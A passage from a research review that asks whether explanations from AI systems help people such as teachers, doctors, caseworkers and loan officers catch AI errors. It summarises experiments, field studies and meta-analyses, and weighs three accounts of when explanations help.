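The tutors resisted wrong advice better than the online participants did, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their overall accuracy was lower (71.2 per cent compared with 74.7 per cent). This is weak evidence about expertise, because the tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, were no better at the task than the online participants.

### Errors in plain sight

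If checking the output protects overseers, professionals should catch errors that are easy to check. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the grade was always three points off. The researchers also randomized whether the grade appeared to come from a colleague or an AI.

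The teachers then gave their own grade. When the proposed grade was too harsh, their grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

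This experiment did not test the effect of explanations, since every teacher saw the same list of marked answers. Goulas and colleagues leave varying how much the AI explains to future work. The teachers only had to count the right answers, yet on average they left nearly half of a three-point error uncorrected, even when it came from a colleague. When the grade was labelled as an AI's, they left about 0.3 points more. Some teachers may have had reasons for a different grade, such as partial credit, but an explanation that makes an error easy to find evidently doesn't guarantee a full correction.

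The paper's explanation of why the label mattered is less well supported. It attributes much of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but it also reports that they rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, even when the grade was too harsh. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so the ratings may partly justify the grades they had already given.

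Doctors can miss an AI's errors even when the evidence comes from their own patients. In two experiments, an AI classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, although all of them responded to it equally. The doctors treated a series of patients and saw who recovered, so they could have discovered that the classification was meaningless, but they still judged the treatment according to the AI's labels. Digital Health Insights reports that the results closely matched those of an earlier study with lay people, so medical training seems to have given no protection. These experiments didn't test explanations either, but they suggest that an explanation would have to overcome people's strong tendency to see what a label leads them to expect.

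### Who uses explanations at work

Trials can show whether an explanation changes decisions, but in a trial the explanation is always on the screen. Researchers who interview or watch people at work can learn whether they open the explanation, how much time they have and what they do when the software interferes with their work. But they can't tell whether decisions would have been worse without the explanation, because people who use explanations may differ in other ways from those who don't.

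Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who should understand these tools best. They observed 11 of them using either SHAP or a generalised additive model (a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature), then surveyed another 197. The task was to find common problems in data and models. Participants often trusted the tools too much or misused them. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and a loan officer given the same charts is unlikely to read them better.

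Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most organisations with explanation tools used them internally. Engineers used them to debug models, while the people affected by a decision seldom saw them. Engineers are well placed to benefit because they can follow up a suspicious explanation by changing the model and testing it again, whereas frontline overseers can usually only accept or reject the output.

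The audience for explanations has probably widened since then. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel write in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) that managers and auditors increasingly use explanations for oversight but often misread them. The researchers had a language model describe charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods in plain words, and showed the charts to 128 people with and without this text. With the text, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI 0.26 points higher. But the experiment measured understanding only through people's own ratings, which were a poor guide in the prediction experiments. If the text makes a misleading chart easier to believe, both ratings could rise even as oversight gets worse.

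The available tools may also offer the wrong kind of explanation. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered shallow explanations, such as pointing out surface features of the input. Interactive adaptation, in which the explanation develops through an exchange with the user, helped users most but was the least common type.

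Lack of time is another obstacle. The factory workers spent about five seconds on a board and the radiologists about ten on an X-ray, which is long enough to glance at a coloured patch but hardly long enough to work through a chart with 20 bars. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, the researchers suspected that some of the health professionals in their study had rushed because understanding the model took a long time. Rushing would probably be worse in a hospital with a full waiting room. The D^3 Institute at Harvard warns of organisations that offer explainability features but leave them unused.

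### Caseworkers and public decisions

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-abuse hotline workers have used a risk score since 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The score runs from 1 to 20, and workers aren't shown which features produced it. For a time, a technical fault gave some families wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined decisions made with these scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

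The workers managed this without explanations, presumably because they had heard the caller's story and could read the family's records. This is some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors in real work, since the errors occurred naturally and nobody was taking part in an experiment. It doesn't show whether explanations would have helped the workers catch more errors or made the wrong scores more convincing.

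*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with workers at a child-welfare agency. The workers relied on their knowledge of circumstances that the model couldn't take into account and on their beliefs about what it could do. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool. Some of their disagreements with the score arose without any error, because the model predicted long-term outcomes while the workers were concerned with whether a child was safe now. A list of features would not resolve that kind of disagreement, though it might make it easier to see.

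Zytek and colleagues showed feature attributions to child-welfare screeners in Sibyl, a tool they developed with the screeners and described in 2021. Thirteen experts took part in one of the evaluations. Their feedback was useful for designing the display, but a study of this size and type can't establish whether screeners who use it make better decisions about children.

Amsterdam wanted a readable model for identifying welfare applications that deserved a closer look. It chose an explainable boosting machine, in which staff can inspect how each feature changes the score. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, report that the model used 15 features. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

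An early version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the city adjusted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. Although every feature and curve in the model was open to inspection, the city found the bias both times by comparing error rates between groups.

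## Pooled results and why studies disagree

Heat maps helped factory inspectors a great deal but barely helped clinicians who were given a biased model. A meta-analysis combines conflicting results like these into one estimate. It first converts each result into a common unit, usually the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. One version, Hedges' g, corrects for small samples. The analyst then averages the g values, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that one group was right 5 points more often than the other.

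The estimated benefit of an explanation depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose officers are right about 60 per cent of applicants on their own, 70 per cent with a model's prediction and 71 per cent with the prediction and an explanation. A study that compares the last group with the first finds a gain of 11 points, but the prediction alone accounts for 10 of them. Only a comparison with people who see just the prediction isolates the explanation's effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested all three conditions. Predictions tended to help people, but adding an explanation brought no further improvement.

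### A small average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the two comparisons separately, using 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies involved classification, where each decision is either right or wrong. Compared with no help, an AI's prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Compared with the prediction alone, the gain was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). For the loan officers, a gain of 0.09 would be less than one percentage point.

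The table breaks down the second comparison.

| Studies | Gain from adding an explanation (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

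Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains (p = 0.02 for the difference between the three risk levels). Typical problems were failing to describe clearly how people were assigned to groups and excluding participants after assignment. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, so the size of the trend is uncertain. The published figures for the middle risk level also conflict, because the interval includes zero but the p-value is 0.02. Still, the lower-risk studies give little reason to expect more than a very small average gain.

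The types of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Only feature attributions showed a significant gain when each type was considered separately, but they may not be the best type, because the intervals for the other two are wide enough to include a larger gain. Haag classifies anchors, which are rules, as counterfactuals, so the analysis can't show how well rules work by themselves.

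For an overseer, the main limitation is that the analysis pools the share of right decisions and does not measure error detection separately. Suppose an AI is right in a share p of cases, and an explanation makes people accept a further share a of its outputs, right and wrong alike. In a choice between two options, their accuracy then changes by

a · (2p − 1)

If the AI is right three-quarters of the time, accepting 1.8 percentage points more of both its correct and its incorrect advice raises people's accuracy by 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that equals the entire pooled gain of 0.09, even though people would miss more of the AI's errors. If this is why accuracy rises, gains should be larger in studies with more accurate AI, but Haag could not test this because most studies didn't report the AI's accuracy or it varied too little.

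*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured people's reliance on right and wrong advice. Explanations and other interventions meant to improve this reliance had a positive effect in seven papers, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. This count ignores the size of the studies and their effects, but it gives no sign of a reliable benefit that the accuracy figures don't show.

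### Other pooled analyses

An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) covered nine articles. According to Haag, it found a similarly small, non-significant gain over the AI output alone. The two analyses share some articles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in decision-making, Schemmer and colleagues also found that explanations were more effective for text than for tables of data, which loan officers typically work with.

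Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and they suggest that researchers may want to give explanations less attention. This evidence is less direct than Haag's second comparison, because experiments with and without explanations may also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

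Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people recognised birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an overseer's knowledge of lending may matter more than the format of the explanation.

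The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update. In its current version, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) report that explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This appears to contradict their earlier result, but it covers only generative AI and still doesn't compare explanations with the AI's output alone. The analysis is also exploratory and doesn't correct for the number of factors tested, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only small samples of papers.

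### Disagreement by chance

Chance can explain some of the disagreement between single studies. If the true gain is 0.09 and a study has 60 people in each group, its result will usually fall between −0.27 and +0.45. One team may therefore report that explanations help and another that they harm, even if both measured the same small effect. A study would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain this small.

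Haag estimates that chance accounts for half the variation between results in the comparison with AI output alone, and for 85 per cent without the five most unusual results. But removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, and those five may come from situations where explanations do help or harm. There are three accounts of what sets such situations apart.

### Cheaper checking

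*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. It compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A route drawn through a maze, as in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is one example. Checking the route can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because a route that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, and there may still be another way out.

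On this account, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, as long as the person can check the answer. Even an obviously bad explanation does little to show that the answer is wrong, because the AI may be right for the wrong reason. The person then has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did just as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so the outcomes could have influenced them. Beating both the person and the AI is also a much stricter test than Haag's, because an explanation can improve on the AI's output alone and still fail it.

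Several results fit the account. Heat maps helped the factory inspectors, who had a reference picture, more than the radiologists, who had none. In the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, everyone had documents for checking the AI's verdict, and explanations did not measurably improve people's sensitivity.

But making checking easy is not enough by itself. The Greek teachers only had to count right answers to correct a proposed grade, yet they left nearly half the error in place. Most people also accepted the chatbot Theta's wrong answers even when the explanation visibly contradicted those answers. The account is therefore better at explaining why many explanations fail than at predicting who will use one that could work.

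### Information that people lack

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could improve decisions before asking whether it does. They first consider an ideal decision-maker, who knows how cases and outcomes are related and uses that knowledge perfectly. They prove that if she already has all the details of a case and the model's prediction, an explanation computed from them can't improve her decisions, because it contains nothing new. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of this ideal, for instance because they can't work out what the details imply.

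The researchers measure the value of information by the best decisions anyone could make with it. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong. An overseer who accepts everything is right 80 times. If the software marks 15 of the wrong outputs and 5 of the right ones, she can reject the marked outputs and be right 90 times, so the marks add ten correct decisions. But if she would have rejected the same 20 outputs anyway, the marks add nothing to what she knows. On this account, researchers should first find out how people decide without explanations and then look for explanations that provide the information they lack.

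Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly without explanations. Highlighted words and similar examples both contained useful information that people's own decisions lacked. The highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the similar examples by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Both results fit the account, although the researchers made these calculations after the experiments.

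In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence interval (3 to 10) overlaps the one for real highlights (7 to 13). Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, so people can't use them to verify a prediction. They may have made people read more carefully, but they may also have made the AI look more convincing. If the AI was more accurate than its users, as it was in the hotel-review task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, accepting more of its predictions would have been enough to raise accuracy.

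Guo and colleagues object to the view that explanations help only when people can use them to check an AI's answer. The objection is sound, because a sign of a possible error can help an overseer decide where to look even if it proves nothing. A confusing reasoning trace may have been such a sign in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, though this is weak evidence.

An explanation can also contain useful information that its reader doesn't use. In a further test, Guo and colleagues had a language model act as an auditor and decide whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The auditor saw between one and five of the most important features in the other model's internal activations. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 points, and five raised it by 4. In the New York flat experiments, people similarly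 corrected a bad prediction less when they could see the formula that produced it.

### Making people think

According to the engagement account, people don't think carefully about explanations unless something makes them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that "cognitive forcing", such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, can reduce overreliance. If this account is right, the same explanation should help more when people have to work with it. Fok and Weld regard evaluative AI as another form of cognitive forcing, and warn that such methods can take more time and effort and leave people less satisfied.

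Some of the strongest support for this account comes from the experiment with a game-playing AI, where people given the same explanation found far more faults if they followed a fixed review procedure. In the New York flat experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better if they had estimated every price beforehand. The account also fits the finding that most of Theta's users never opened its links.

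But effort alone doesn't make an explanation useful. The tutors who judged praise spent longer on each case when they had an explanation, but got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Tests of cognitive forcing also need to count how often people reject right answers, as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

The three accounts are compatible, since a person may need to pay attention, learn something new and be able to check it easily. An experiment could separate them by varying each condition independently and measuring sensitivity. But Haag observes that many studies focus on comparing types of explanation, often without considering whether the explanation suits the task.
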